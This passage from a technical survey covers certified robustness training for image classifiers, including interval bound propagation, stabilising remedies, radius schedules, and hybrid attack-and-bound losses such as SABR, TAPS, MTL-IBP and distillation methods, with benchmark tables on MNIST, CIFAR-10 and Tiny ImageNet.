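When the margin is very negative, cross-entropy is roughly its absolute value, so a lower bound of −1,000 gives a loss of about 1,000. A network that gives all ten classes the same score has a loss of ln 10, or about 2.30. Training can therefore remove almost all of the loss without learning to tell the classes apart. It can do this by shrinking the weights, as in the earlier example where halving two weights lowered the IBP loss but not the true worst-case loss. It can also switch neurons off, since a neuron that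 is always off passes no interval width to the next layer. If either process goes far enough, the network gives every image the same answer.

The evidence is stronger for the beginning and end of this process than for the middle. Shi and colleagues measured the widths of the bounds in an untrained network and the share of dead neurons after training, and Gowal and colleagues measured the final accuracy. The claim that the bounds flag nearly every example at first is inferred from the widths, and the claim that the weights shrink is inferred from the loss. Many of the early flags are correct, because an untrained network misclassifies about nine in ten unperturbed images, but slack in the bounds inflates the size of the loss.

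### Initial weights, batch normalisation and two penalties

Shi and colleagues' first remedy is to draw the initial weights from a normal distribution with standard deviation

$$\sigma = \frac{\sqrt{2\pi}}{n}$$

The average absolute value of such a weight is $\sqrt{2/\pi}\,\sigma$, which makes the difference gain exactly 1. In the layer with 32,768 inputs, the weights are on average 45 times smaller than under Xavier initialisation. Residual networks add a layer's input to its output, which doubles the width of the bounds, so the weights after each such connection also have to be halved.

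Small weights also weaken the ordinary signal. Each layer multiplies the signal's variance by π/n, so a layer with 576 inputs reduces its standard deviation to about 7% of the previous value. The intervals stop growing but are still wide compared with the signal, which fits the earlier finding that rescaling the weights leaves tightness unchanged.

Batch normalisation restores the signal. It shifts and scales each neuron's input to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 across a batch of images, then applies a learned scale and shift. Shi and colleagues add it to every convolutional and hidden fully connected layer, and compute the mean and variance from unperturbed images. Centring the intervals near 0 also leaves fewer neurons permanently off. Shi and colleagues tested the two operations separately on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255.

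| Batch normalisation | Neurons always on | Neurons always off | Verified error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4% | 90.6% | 69.9% |
| Shift only | 13.5% | 84.7% | 68.1% |
| Scale only | 16.9% | 80.4% | 67.8% |
| Both | 21.3% | 75.9% | 65.6% |

Batch normalisation partly undoes the new initialisation, because scaling up a weak signal also widens its interval. Shi and colleagues tracked the logarithm of the ratio of the average interval width in the last layer to that at the input. In the first epoch, it was 16.3 with the old initialisation and 11.6 with the new one. A few epochs later, the values were 11.9 and 11.2. If these are natural logarithms, the new initialisation made the last layer's intervals about 100 times narrower at first, but only about two times narrower a few epochs later.

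Two penalties keep up the pressure while the radius is increasing. Let $\Delta_0$ be the average width of the input intervals and $\Delta_i$ the average width in hidden layer i, out of m layers. With a tolerance t, the first penalty is

$$L_{\text{width}} = \frac{1}{tm}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\text{ReLU}\!\left(t - \frac{\Delta_0}{\Delta_i}\right)$$

Shi and colleagues set t to 0.5, so the penalty applies to a layer only when its intervals are more than twice as wide as those at the input.

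The second penalty balances neurons that are always on against neurons that are always off. Let $\alpha_i$ be the sum of the interval centres of the first group divided by the sum for the second group, with the sign reversed to make it positive. Let $\beta_i$ be the same kind of ratio for the groups' contributions to the variance of the centres. Then

$$L_{\text{balance}} = \frac{1}{tm}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left[\text{ReLU}\!\left(t - \min\!\big(\alpha_i, \tfrac{1}{\alpha_i}\big)\right) + \text{ReLU}\!\left(t - \min\!\big(\beta_i, \tfrac{1}{\beta_i}\big)\right)\right]$$

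which is zero as long as both ratios stay between 0.5 and 2. Both penalties have the weight $\lambda_0(1 - \varepsilon/\varepsilon_{\text{target}})$, so they vanish when the radius reaches its target. On CIFAR-10, changing $\lambda_0$ from 0.1 to 2 moved the verified error by at most 1.5 percentage points.

The next table shows what each part contributes on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Each figure is the average of five runs of 160 epochs.

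| Batch normalisation | New initialisation | Width penalty | Balance penalty | Standard error | Verified error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | no | no | no | 57.08% | 69.43% |
| Convolutional layers | no | no | no | 57.21% | 69.21% |
| All layers | no | no | no | 53.80% | 67.01% |
| All layers | yes | no | no | 54.59% | 67.63% |
| All layers | yes | yes | no | 53.08% | 66.74% |
| All layers | yes | no | yes | 53.29% | 66.46% |
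| All layers | no | yes | yes | 52.45% | 66.34% |
| All layers | yes | yes | yes | 51.72% | 65.58% |

The largest single gain, a 2.2-point drop in verified error, came from normalising the hidden fully connected layer, which earlier work had left unnormalised. That layer has 32,768 inputs, and the intervals explode most there. The new initialisation alone made the result slightly worse, and it helped only when combined with the penalties.

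Every network in this table trained without collapsing, even the one with no remedies, because the radius rose gradually over 80 epochs in all of them. The experiment therefore shows which remedies improve the final network, but not which would prevent a collapse.

The remedies are also specific to IBP. With CROWN-IBP, batch normalisation reduced the verified error from 68.02% to 66.93%, but the initialisation and the penalties made no significant difference. Linear relaxation is exact for neurons that are always on, so training is less likely to switch them off.

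### Raising the radius gradually

Gowal and colleagues train on a mixture of the ordinary loss and the bound loss:

$$L = \kappa\, L_{\text{ordinary}} + (1-\kappa)\, L_{\text{bound}}(\varepsilon)$$

Training starts with κ = 1 and ε = 0, which is ordinary training. After a short warm-up, κ falls linearly to 0.5 or 0 while ε rises linearly to its target. When ε is 0, the bound loss equals the ordinary loss. As ε rises, the bounds loosen gradually, and the network can tighten them before the radius grows much further. Meanwhile, the ordinary loss discourages the network from giving every image the same answer.

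| Dataset | Total steps | Ordinary training | Increasing radius | Learning rate reduced at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 60,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 | 15,000 and 25,000 |
| CIFAR-10 and SVHN | 100,000 | 5,000 | 50,000 | 60,000 and 90,000 |
| ImageNet, reduced size | 200,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 120,000 and 180,000 |

In every case, the learning rate stays high until the radius reaches its target. Gowal and colleagues say they use the schedule mainly because intervals explode in larger networks.

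The radius has to increase most slowly at the start. With a gain of 150,000, even a radius of 0.00001 makes the intervals in the last hidden layer 3 wide. Shi and colleagues therefore raise the radius exponentially during the first quarter of the increase and linearly after that. On CIFAR-10, their longer schedule has one epoch of ordinary training, 80 epochs of increasing radius and 79 at the full radius.

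Their remedies shorten the schedule but still need one. When they cut the increase to 20 epochs and the whole run to 70, the verified error of the full method rose from 65.58% to 68.81%. Even so, 160 epochs is very short compared with earlier work. The best previous CROWN-IBP result, 66.62%, took 2,000 epochs, including 900 for warm-up. It also took about 20 times as much computation.

### Penalising interval width throughout training

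Morawiecki, Śmieja and colleagues (2019), in *Fast and Stable Interval Bounds Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, had earlier tried a simpler penalty. They add the squared widths of all intervals in all layers to Gowal and colleagues' loss:

$$L = \kappa\, L_{\text{ordinary}} + (1-\kappa)\, L_{\text{bound}}(\varepsilon) + \sum_{k=1}^{K}\|\overline{z}_k - \underline{z}_k\|^2$$

Here $\underline{z}_k$ and $\overline{z}_k$ are the lower and upper limits in layer k. The penalty directly discourages wide intervals in every layer, whereas the bound loss acts only on the output.

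The penalty rescued training in two experiments. The first, on MNIST at 0.4, increased the radius 2.5 times faster than the original schedule. Plain IBP didn't converge and its hidden intervals never settled, but the network with the penalty trained successfully. The second used the original schedule on CIFAR-10 at 4/255. Plain IBP reached a standard error of about 20%, but its verified error stayed at 100% for more than 100 epochs. With the penalty, the verified error fell steadily. Morawiecki and colleagues say the original schedule increases the radius over 150 epochs on CIFAR-10, so much of that delay probably came before the radius reached its full value, and plain IBP might have recovered later.

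These experiments are better evidence about interval widths than a correlation would be, because the penalty changes the widths directly. The penalty mainly speeds up training. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, verified error after 100 epochs was more than 20 points lower than with plain IBP, but the two methods were mostly comparable by the end of training.

A width penalty can encourage a collapse, since shrinking all the weights easily reduces it. Shi and colleagues warn of this and say that their version needs batch normalisation to work well. Morawiecki and colleagues list no batch normalisation in their networks, so only the classification losses oppose the shrinking. Their penalty also applies to any width and stays on at the full radius, while Shi and colleagues' version applies only when the width more than doubles, and it fades out.

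### Signs that a run is failing

Several quantities can reveal a failing run early:

- Accuracy on unperturbed images is at chance level, about 10% on CIFAR-10 or 11.35% on MNIST. The network is probably giving every image the same answer. Measures of slack won't reveal this, because the bounds of a constant network are exact and its certified accuracy equals its standard accuracy. A network in which a whole layer has died can't recover, so it's better to restart with a slower increase than to wait.
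- The bound loss stays close to the logarithm of the number of classes, which is 2.30 for ten classes and 5.30 for the 200 in Tiny ImageNet. All the scores are then nearly equal. These values come from the loss formula, not from a reported run.
- Standard accuracy is good but the verified error remains at 100%, as in the CIFAR-10 run at 4/255. The network is learning from the ordinary loss alone, and its hidden intervals are probably too wide. A width penalty is the remedy with direct evidence here.
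- The share of neurons that are always off keeps rising. A high share isn't alarming in itself, since it was 76% in Shi and colleagues' best configuration. In their run without batch normalisation or penalties, the imbalance grew very large in the later epochs of the warm-up.
- The loss jumps when the radius increases and doesn't come back down. Some increase in verified error is normal at this stage because the task is getting harder. If the average width in the hidden layers is also growing, the radius is probably rising too fast. With CROWN, a jump can also come from a discontinuity in the bound, which a slower schedule wouldn't remove.

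### Training at a larger radius than the test radius

Once training is stable, it can help to increase the training radius beyond the target radius. Gowal and colleagues trained MNIST networks at radii of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 and tested each at many radii. The table shows which training radius gave the lowest verified error for IBP and for Wong and colleagues' linear relaxation.

| Test radius | Best training radius, IBP | Verified error, IBP | Best training radius, linear relaxation | Verified error, linear relaxation |
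|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 2.23% | 0.1 | 3.01% |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 4.48% | 0.2 | 7.27% |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 8.05% | 0.3 | 26.92% |

Gowal and colleagues chose the training radius using the errors reported in the table, so the figures are a little optimistic. Training at a larger radius probably helps because a network certified at 0.4 on its training images has margin to spare at 0.3. New images tend to have smaller margins, but the spare margin lets more of them pass. Shi and colleagues train at 0.2 to test at 0.1, and at 0.4 to test at 0.3, and describe the practice as a way to reduce overfitting.

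For the linear relaxation, a larger training radius did not help at any of these test radii. Results worsened quickly as the training radius grew, and this decline must have outweighed any benefit from the spare margin.

On CIFAR-10, Gowal and colleagues trained at a radius 10% larger than the test radius, but Shi and colleagues found that this made little difference and dropped it. At a radius of 8/255, their networks misclassify about half of the unperturbed images, so they probably overfit too little for the extra regularisation from a larger radius to help.

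A larger training radius can also include label-changing points that the test radius would exclude. This isn't a concern on CIFAR-10, where a radius 10% above 8/255 is 0.035, a third of the half-distance limit. On MNIST, 0.4 exceeds the half-distance limit, and people relabelled far more of the altered digits at 0.4 than at 0.3. A network trained at 0.4 for a test at 0.3 therefore learns to ignore many more real changes of digit. Its verified error at 0.3 can still improve, because that measure is also based on the original label being correct throughout the ball.

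### Settings in current use

*CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2025) combines most of these remedies in one library for certified training. All its bound-based methods use Shi and colleagues' initialisation and warm-up penalties, along with batch normalisation. The radius rises from 0 to its target and stays there for the rest of training. The learning rate is constant during the increase and falls twice afterwards.

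They also found two faults in how existing code handled batch normalisation. Some programs split a batch into parts to save memory and computed the mean and variance for each part separately. Others used different statistics for the ordinary loss and the bound loss within a single step, so the two losses were computed on slightly different networks and combining them didn't work properly. The library computes the statistics once for the whole batch and uses them throughout.

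Networks trained with previously published settings often overfitted. Mao and colleagues addressed this by penalizing the absolute size of the weights rather than relying on a larger radius, and they increased the penalty until training and validation performance roughly matched. With all these changes, plain IBP certified 55.99% of CIFAR-10 images at 2/255, up from the 52.85% published for Shi and colleagues' method. At 8/255 the figure rose only from 34.97% to 35.28%. Part of both gains may come from a stronger verifier.

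Kaulen and colleagues leave more of the schedule to their automatic search. It sets the lengths of the warm-up and the increase, the first and last values of κ, the weight of Shi and colleagues' penalties, and a factor that multiplies the training radius. It allows up to five epochs of ordinary training, where recent work had used at most one, and includes the gradual change in κ, which recent work had dropped as unnecessary.

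## Reducing the accuracy lost to false alarms

Bound-based training lowers accuracy a lot even when it runs smoothly. Mao and colleagues trained the same seven-layer convolutional architecture on CIFAR-10 with different methods. Ordinary training reached a standard accuracy of 91.27%, attack-based training at a radius of 2/255 reached 88.67%, and IBP at the same radius reached 67.49%. The attack-trained network also withstood more attacks than the IBP network, so the 21-point gap between them comes from training on bounds rather than from the demand for robustness. Several methods try to narrow this gap by reducing the slack that enters the loss.

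### Mixing in the ordinary loss

MixTrain, the 2018 method of Wang and colleagues, grew out of an experiment on a small CIFAR-10 network. They trained it for 60 epochs with a linear relaxation and then switched to ordinary training, which lowered the ordinary loss but raised the bound loss. When they reversed the order on another network, bound-based training lowered the bound loss but raised the ordinary loss. The conflict appeared only after the early epochs. Since each switch dropped one of the losses entirely, the experiment shows that reducing one doesn't automatically reduce the other, but it leaves open whether a network can keep both low.

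Like Gowal and colleagues' method, MixTrain minimises a weighted sum of the ordinary loss and the bound loss. It adjusts α, the weight of the bound loss, after every epoch rather than on a fixed schedule, adding 0.05 if accuracy on a sample of training images is above a target and subtracting 0.05 if it isn't. To save time, it computes bounds for only a few images in each batch. With one bounded image per batch of 50, the small CIFAR-10 network had a certified accuracy of 37.6% on test images under the adaptive rule, compared with 30.9% when α was fixed at 0.5. Standard accuracy was about 71.5% in both cases. Bounding 20 images per batch raised certified accuracy to 45.4% but increased training time from 15 minutes to 2 hours and 42 minutes.

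The CIFAR-10 radius in these experiments is 0.0348 on rescaled pixels, or about 2/255 on ordinary ones. On a larger convolutional network, MixTrain reached about 50% certified accuracy in four and a half hours, with a standard accuracy of 74.1%. Training on the linear relaxation alone took 13 hours to reach the same certified accuracy, with a standard accuracy of 64.9%. MixTrain's nine-point advantage in standard accuracy therefore isn't just a result of faster training.

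The ordinary loss carries no information about perturbed inputs, however. Later methods combine the bounds with an attack instead.

### Attacks inside a relaxed hidden layer

In *Adversarial Training and Provable Defenses* (2020), Balunović and Vechev introduced COLT, which runs the attack in a hidden layer. It first uses a relaxation to compute a set that contains every combination of values the layer can take for inputs in the perturbation ball. The attack then searches this set for the point with the highest loss. The relaxation of the early layers adds slack, but the later layers add none because the attack passes individual points through them.

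Some points in the relaxed set correspond to no input. In the earlier network with the margin ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x + 0.5) + 0.1, for example, the relaxation at a radius of 1.2 allowed the first neuron an impossible output of −0.18. An attack on that hidden layer could choose this value and find a spurious violation, which an attack on the input cannot do.

TAPS, a method from 2023, also attacks a hidden layer, using IBP for the early layers and PGD for the later ones. IBP overestimates the range of values entering the later layers, while PGD may miss the worst point in that range, so the two errors partly cancel. TAPS runs a separate attack for each wrong class because a certificate requires a positive margin against each. It also passes gradients from the attack back through the interval bounds, so each update can adjust the early layers too.

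TAPS helps only when several layers follow the split. In the original two-neuron network, without the added 0.1, IBP bounds the first neuron between 0.5 and 1.5 and the second between 0 and 1 at a radius of 0.5. PGD searches this box and finds the corner (0.5, 1), where the margin is −0.5. IBP alone gives the same margin, since the only remaining step is a subtraction. In a deeper network, IBP would add slack at every later layer, which TAPS avoids.

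### A small box around the attacked input

SABR, from Müller and colleagues (2023), keeps IBP for the whole network but applies it to a smaller region than the full perturbation ball. PGD first finds an attacked input. SABR then centres a box of radius λε on that input, where λ is between 0 and 1, moving the centre to within (1 − λ)ε of the original example if needed to keep the box inside the ball. IBP propagates this box through the network. At λ = 1 the box is the whole ball, and at λ = 0 it is just the attacked input. For CIFAR-10 at 2/255, SABR also shrinks the intervals at every ReLU.

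In the two-neuron network with a perturbation radius of 0.5, the slack is twice the radius of the box. Setting λ = 0.1 shrinks the box's radius to 0.05, which reduces the slack from 1 to 0.1 and raises the lower bound on the margin from −0.5 to 0.4. STAPS uses SABR's small box as the input to TAPS.

### One coefficient between attack and bound

*Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (2024) describes a general family to which SABR also belongs. A loss is expressive if a coefficient α can move it continuously from the attack loss at α = 0 to the bound loss at α = 1, without ever decreasing as α rises. The paper proposes three simple ways to do this with IBP:

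- CC-IBP mixes the margins, then computes the loss from $(1-\alpha)\,m_{\text{attack}} + \alpha\,m_{\text{IBP}}$.
- MTL-IBP mixes the losses: $(1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{attack}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{IBP}}$.
- Exp-IBP multiplies powers of the losses: $L_{\text{attack}}^{\,1-\alpha} \cdot L_{\text{IBP}}^{\,\alpha}$.

The two-neuron network at a radius of 0.5 shows how much slack each method lets through when α or λ is 0.1.

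| Loss | Value |
|---|---|
| True worst case, and attack | 0.474 |
| Exp-IBP | 0.510 |
| SABR and CC-IBP | 0.513 |
| MTL-IBP | 0.524 |
| IBP, and TAPS split after the hidden neurons | 0.974 |

The methods differ more when the intervals become extremely wide. Suppose an untrained deep network has an attack loss of 2.3 and an IBP loss of 10,000. With α = 0.1, MTL-IBP gives a loss of about 1,002, nearly all of it from the bound, while Exp-IBP gives about 5.3.

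Useful coefficients can be much smaller than 0.1. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* used a related loss and tested values of α from 0.05 down to 0.0005 on Tiny ImageNet at a radius of 1/255. As α fell, standard accuracy and accuracy under attack both rose. Certified accuracy rose at first, then dropped sharply once the bound had too little weight to keep the network verifiable.

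### What the verifier has to make up for

Unlike the IBP loss, none of these replacements is a guaranteed upper bound on the worst-case loss. Suppose an attack finds a loss of 0.2 when the true worst case is 0.8 and the IBP loss is 2. MTL-IBP with α = 0.1 then gives 0.38, less than half the true value. SABR can also underestimate the worst-case loss if the attack misses the worst input and the small box doesn't reach it. A low training loss therefore doesn't prove that the network is robust, and a separate sound verifier has to certify it after training.

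Certifying these networks mostly requires a complete verifier, because their intervals are no longer tight enough for IBP. Mao and colleagues compared the methods in their CTBench library, using the same architecture, training code and complete verifier for each. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results in per cent. The difference between accuracy under attack and certified accuracy is the share of images that remained undecided.

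| Training | Standard, 2/255 | Certified, 2/255 | Under attack, 2/255 | Standard, 8/255 | Certified, 8/255 | Under attack, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 88.67 | about 0 | 72.41 | 78.71 | about 0 | 35.93 |
| IBP | 67.49 | 55.99 | 56.10 | 48.51 | 35.28 | 35.48 |
| SABR | 77.86 | 63.61 | 65.56 | 52.71 | 35.34 | 36.11 |
| TAPS | 74.44 | 61.27 | 62.62 | 49.96 | 35.25 | 35.69 |
| STAPS | 77.05 | 64.21 | 66.09 | 51.49 | 35.11 | 35.54 |
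| MTL-IBP | 78.82 | 64.41 | 67.69 | 54.28 | 35.41 | 36.02 |

(The zeros for PGD rest on ten images, none of which the verifier could certify within 1,000 seconds. The original publication of MTL-IBP reported a certified accuracy of 63.24% at 2/255.)

At a radius of 2/255, the verifier left 0.1% of images undecided on the IBP network and 3.3% on the MTL-IBP network. Training with less slack in the bounds therefore left more images undecided, but the increase was much smaller than MTL-IBP's gain in certified accuracy.

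Verification also takes a lot of computing time. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, Kaulen and colleagues spent 1,311 hours verifying the MTL-IBP networks they had selected for CIFAR-10 at 2/255, and 1,585 hours verifying the SABR networks. A limit of 100 seconds reduced these times to 208 and 227 hours without changing which settings performed best. They argue that research should aim for networks that are quick to verify instead of using ever longer time limits to certify a few more images.

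### Weaker regularisation at small and large radii

In the table, MTL-IBP's lead over IBP in certified accuracy shrinks from 8.4 points at a radius of 2/255 to 0.1 points at 8/255, although its standard accuracy is still almost six points higher at the larger radius. On MNIST at a radius of 0.3, the best published result for a newer method was 0.52 points ahead of IBP, but the lead fell to 0.15 points when Mao and colleagues tuned every method properly.

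To see how regularisation affects these results, they measured propagation tightness, which is high when training has forced the weights into a pattern that suits intervals. At the small radii, 0.1 on MNIST and 2/255 on CIFAR-10, networks with lower tightness always had higher certified accuracy, and the best networks had a tightness close to 0. At the larger radii, 0.3 and 8/255, all the networks had much higher tightness, and this relationship no longer held. Networks with similar tightness differed considerably in certified accuracy, and the one with the lowest tightness wasn't always the best.

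Mao and colleagues conclude that reducing regularisation in the wrong way can hurt certified accuracy, especially at large radii. The comparison covers only a few training methods, which differ in more than their regularisation, so it can't establish that lower tightness causes the gains. But less regularisation also helped, up to a point, in the sweep over α on Tiny ImageNet, which varied the weight of the bound directly.

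Inactive neurons explain less than earlier work suggested. Shi and colleagues treated a high share of them as harmful, but on MNIST at a perturbation radius of 0.1, TAPS and MTL-IBP switched off more neurons than IBP and still had better standard and certified accuracy. At 0.3, they kept more neurons active than IBP. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, none of the bound-based methods kept more neurons active than IBP, which may be one reason they all have similar certified accuracy.

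The methods also fail on many of the same images. Mao and colleagues tested six MNIST networks, each trained with a different bound-based method, on the 10,000 test images. They found 93 images that no network could certify at a radius of 0.1, and 452 at 0.3. If the failures at 0.3 had been independent, the expected number would have been zero. They suggest that some images are intrinsically difficult. Some of the 452 may be within 0.3 of an image of another digit, in which case tighter bounds would not help, but nobody has checked.

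### Learning from an attack-trained teacher

Two papers from 2026 try to recover more accuracy through distillation, in which one network (the student) learns to imitate another (the teacher). In both papers, the teacher is trained on attacks, and the student also trains on bounds.

*Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, published in February, does this with the features, the values that enter a network's last layer. Let $t_i$ be the teacher's value for feature i on the unperturbed image. The method, called CC-Dist, builds an interval for the student's value by mixing its value under attack with its IBP limits, using the same α as CC-IBP. It then measures the distance from $t_i$ to the farther end of the interval:

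$$L = L_{\text{CC-IBP}} + \beta \sum_i \max\left\{(\underline{h}_i - t_i)^2,\; (\overline{h}_i - t_i)^2\right\}$$

Here $\underline{h}_i$ and $\overline{h}_i$ are the ends of the mixed interval. The extra term is small only if the student's features stay close to the teacher's throughout that interval. The table shows averages over six runs on CIFAR-10.

| Radius | Training | Standard accuracy | Under AutoAttack | Certified accuracy |
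|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | CC-IBP | 79.83% | 69.03% | 63.51% |
| 2/255 | CC-Dist | 81.59% | 70.62% | 64.43% |
| 8/255 | CC-IBP | 54.13% | 36.06% | 34.89% |
| 8/255 | CC-Dist | 55.18% | 36.40% | 35.05% |

The gains at 2/255 are clearly larger than the variation between runs, but at 8/255 only the gain in standard accuracy is. The teachers had standard accuracies of 88.23% at 2/255 and 78.16% at 8/255, so distillation closed about a fifth of the gap in standard accuracy between CC-IBP and the teacher at the smaller radius and about 4% at the larger one. Teachers with only ordinary training gave worse results, so the student seems to benefit from the teacher's robustness.

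*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, from June, uses the teacher's predicted probabilities instead of its features. Its method, AD-CERT, asks the student to give the attacked image $x'$ the same probabilities that the teacher gives the original image:

$$L = (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(P_{\text{teacher}}(x)\,\|\,P_{\text{student}}(x')\big) + \alpha\,L_{\text{IBP}}$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) is zero when the student's and teacher's probabilities match. Its derivative with respect to the student's score for each class is the student's probability minus the teacher's. With an ordinary label, the loss keeps pushing the margins up without limit, but this term stops pushing them up at a finite value. If the teacher gives one class a probability of 0.9 and another 0.05, the student's target margin between them is ln(0.9/0.05), or about 2.9.

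AD-CERT still takes its target from the unperturbed image. Like an inherited label, this target is right for the whole ball only if every point in it belongs to the same class as the image, so AD-CERT does not protect against label-changing points.

The next table compares both methods with older ones. Each cell gives standard accuracy, then certified accuracy, in per cent.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 |
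|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 67.49 / 55.99 | 48.51 / 35.28 | 26.77 / 19.82 |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82 / 64.41 | 54.28 / 35.41 | 35.97 / 27.73 |
| CC-Dist | 81.59 / 64.43 | 55.18 / 35.05 | 43.86 / 27.61 |
| AD-CERT | 79.21 / 65.08 | 53.69 / 35.84 | 40.06 / 28.19 |
| SortNet | 67.72 / 56.94 | 54.84 / 40.39 | 25.69 / 18.18 |

On MNIST, AD-CERT reached 99.25% standard and 98.53% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.1, and 98.85% and 93.98% at 0.3.

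AD-CERT has the highest certified accuracy of the ReLU networks in every column, but its lead over CC-Dist is less than a point. At 8/255, CC-Dist's average is uncertain by half a point either way, so the ranking there could easily change. CC-Dist has the higher standard accuracy throughout.

The June paper also retrained CC-Dist with AD-CERT's teacher and settings. At 2/255, CC-Dist then certified 59.80% of images, compared with 65.20% for AD-CERT and 64.43% for CC-Dist in the February paper. The most important settings were the same as in February, so the June paper names the teacher as the main remaining difference, though it acknowledges that more tuning might narrow the gap. The 4.6-point drop from CC-Dist's February result suggests that the method is sensitive to such choices, so this test probably overstates AD-CERT's 5.4-point advantage.

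SortNet, which does not use ReLUs, is built so that no output can change by more than the input does in the ℓ∞ norm. A margin of more than 2ε therefore proves robustness without any relaxation. SortNet is about five points ahead at 8/255 but far behind at the smaller radii. The February paper suggests that ReLU networks may have fundamental limitations at 8/255. The small progress since IBP is consistent with this, though a better training method could still prove it wrong.

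### Comparing methods over a range of settings

All the figures above describe one configuration per method. Kaulen and colleagues searched automatically for each method's best trade-offs, running 300 trials per method and benchmark. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, SABR gained more than a point on both measures over its earlier results, and CROWN-IBP gained almost six points of standard accuracy. On Tiny ImageNet, MTL-IBP gained about two points on both measures, mainly through a smaller α and different training and attack radii.

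At 8/255, each of the four methods compared gave some of the best trade-offs between standard and certified accuracy. IBP and CROWN-IBP had the highest certified accuracy among networks with high standard accuracy, while SABR and MTL-IBP did better where certified accuracy was highest. The differences were small throughout. This agrees with CTBench on certified accuracy but not on standard accuracy, where much of MTL-IBP's apparent advantage over IBP came from tuning.

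Giving the ordinary loss more weight for longer, as MixTrain had done in 2018, improved the trade-off for plain IBP. Training at a radius larger than the test radius also had a strong effect at 8/255 and raised certified accuracy. Shi and colleagues had seen little difference from this on CIFAR-10, but they hadn't tuned the other settings with it.

Kaulen and colleagues also point out that researchers commonly choose settings using test images. Kaulen's group did the same to keep their results comparable, but when they chose settings using a fifth of the training images instead, every method's test results got worse. Holding out those images may have left less data for training, which could explain part of the drop. Still, published accuracies, including CTBench's, are probably somewhat too high.

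### When over-approximation helps attack-based training

Slack makes a bound loss overestimate the worst case, but a bound loss can also correct for an attack that underestimates it. PGD needs several steps for every training image, so a single-step attack such as the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes much less computation. At larger radii, however, training with a single-step attack is prone to catastrophic overfitting, in which the network's accuracy under PGD suddenly falls to almost zero partway through training while its accuracy under the single-step attack stays high.

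This happens when the loss stops being close to linear inside the ball. FGSM follows the slope at the original image and always lands on a corner of the ball. If the loss curves, it can be much higher elsewhere in the ball, and the network has only learned to give the right answer where FGSM lands. Intervals tend to be wide when the loss curves this way, so De Palma, Durand and colleagues (2024), in *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness*, tested whether a bound loss could prevent the failure.

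They used MTL-IBP, Exp-IBP and a cheaper penalty of their own called ForwAbs, which adds the following width to the attack loss:

$$\lambda\,\mathbf{1}^{\top}\,|W_n| \cdots |W_2|\,|W_1|\,(2\varepsilon\,\mathbf{1})$$

This is the total width of the IBP output intervals if every ReLU is on. It can't be smaller than the real IBP width, because a ReLU never widens an interval. Computing it takes only one pass through the network.

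The first test trained an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 for 30 epochs. Training with FGSM alone failed about halfway through at a radius of 8/255 and by the third epoch at 24/255. Each of the three additions prevented the failure at both radii. They also worked with N-FGSM, which adds random noise before the step and, on its own, fails only at larger radii. At 24/255, all three then produced networks that withstood AutoAttack better than those trained with five-step PGD, and training took less time.

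De Palma and colleagues tuned the coefficients for a perturbation radius of 24/255. At 12/255, the same coefficients made the network much less robust than one trained with N-FGSM alone. Tuning for robustness at 24/255 also reduced standard accuracy considerably. Tuning separately for each radius can avoid some of these losses.

They then trained the seven-layer network from the certified-training literature for 160 epochs, gradually increasing the radius, with coefficients mostly tuned for each setting. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack, averaged over five runs.

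| Training | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CIFAR-10, 16/255 | CIFAR-10, 24/255 | CIFAR-100, 24/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-FGSM | 37.76% | 7.13% | 0.23% | 0.02% |
| N-FGSM with ForwAbs | 37.92% | 17.61% | 14.39% | 4.31% |
| PGD, 5 steps | 37.32% | 18.19% | 11.47% | 5.52% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 40.14% | 21.13% | 15.14% | 6.15% |
| IBP, no attack | 29.43% | 21.72% | 16.73% | 3.78% |

Plain IBP, the method with the loosest bounds, gave the most robust network on CIFAR-10 at 24/255. It also led at 16/255, but by less than the uncertainty, and at 8/255 it was almost 11 points behind ten-step PGD. On CIFAR-100, both versions of PGD beat every bound-based method.

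The benefit also depends on the architecture and the data. Before training, the IBP loss was more than ten billion times as large in the deep residual network as in the seven-layer network, which made MTL-IBP very sensitive to its coefficient. On SVHN, the residual network never suffered catastrophic overfitting with N-FGSM alone, but adding MTL-IBP caused it at a radius of 12/255. On CIFAR-100, ELLE, which directly penalizes nonlinearity in the loss, worked better than the bound losses at every radius.

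The labels are also less certain at the radii where the bound losses helped most. On CIFAR-10, 24/255 is just below the half-distance limit, and in the study by Sharif and colleagues, changes of up to 25/255 reliably fooled people. Some of the accuracy under attack at 24/255 may therefore come from images on which the network should have changed its answer.
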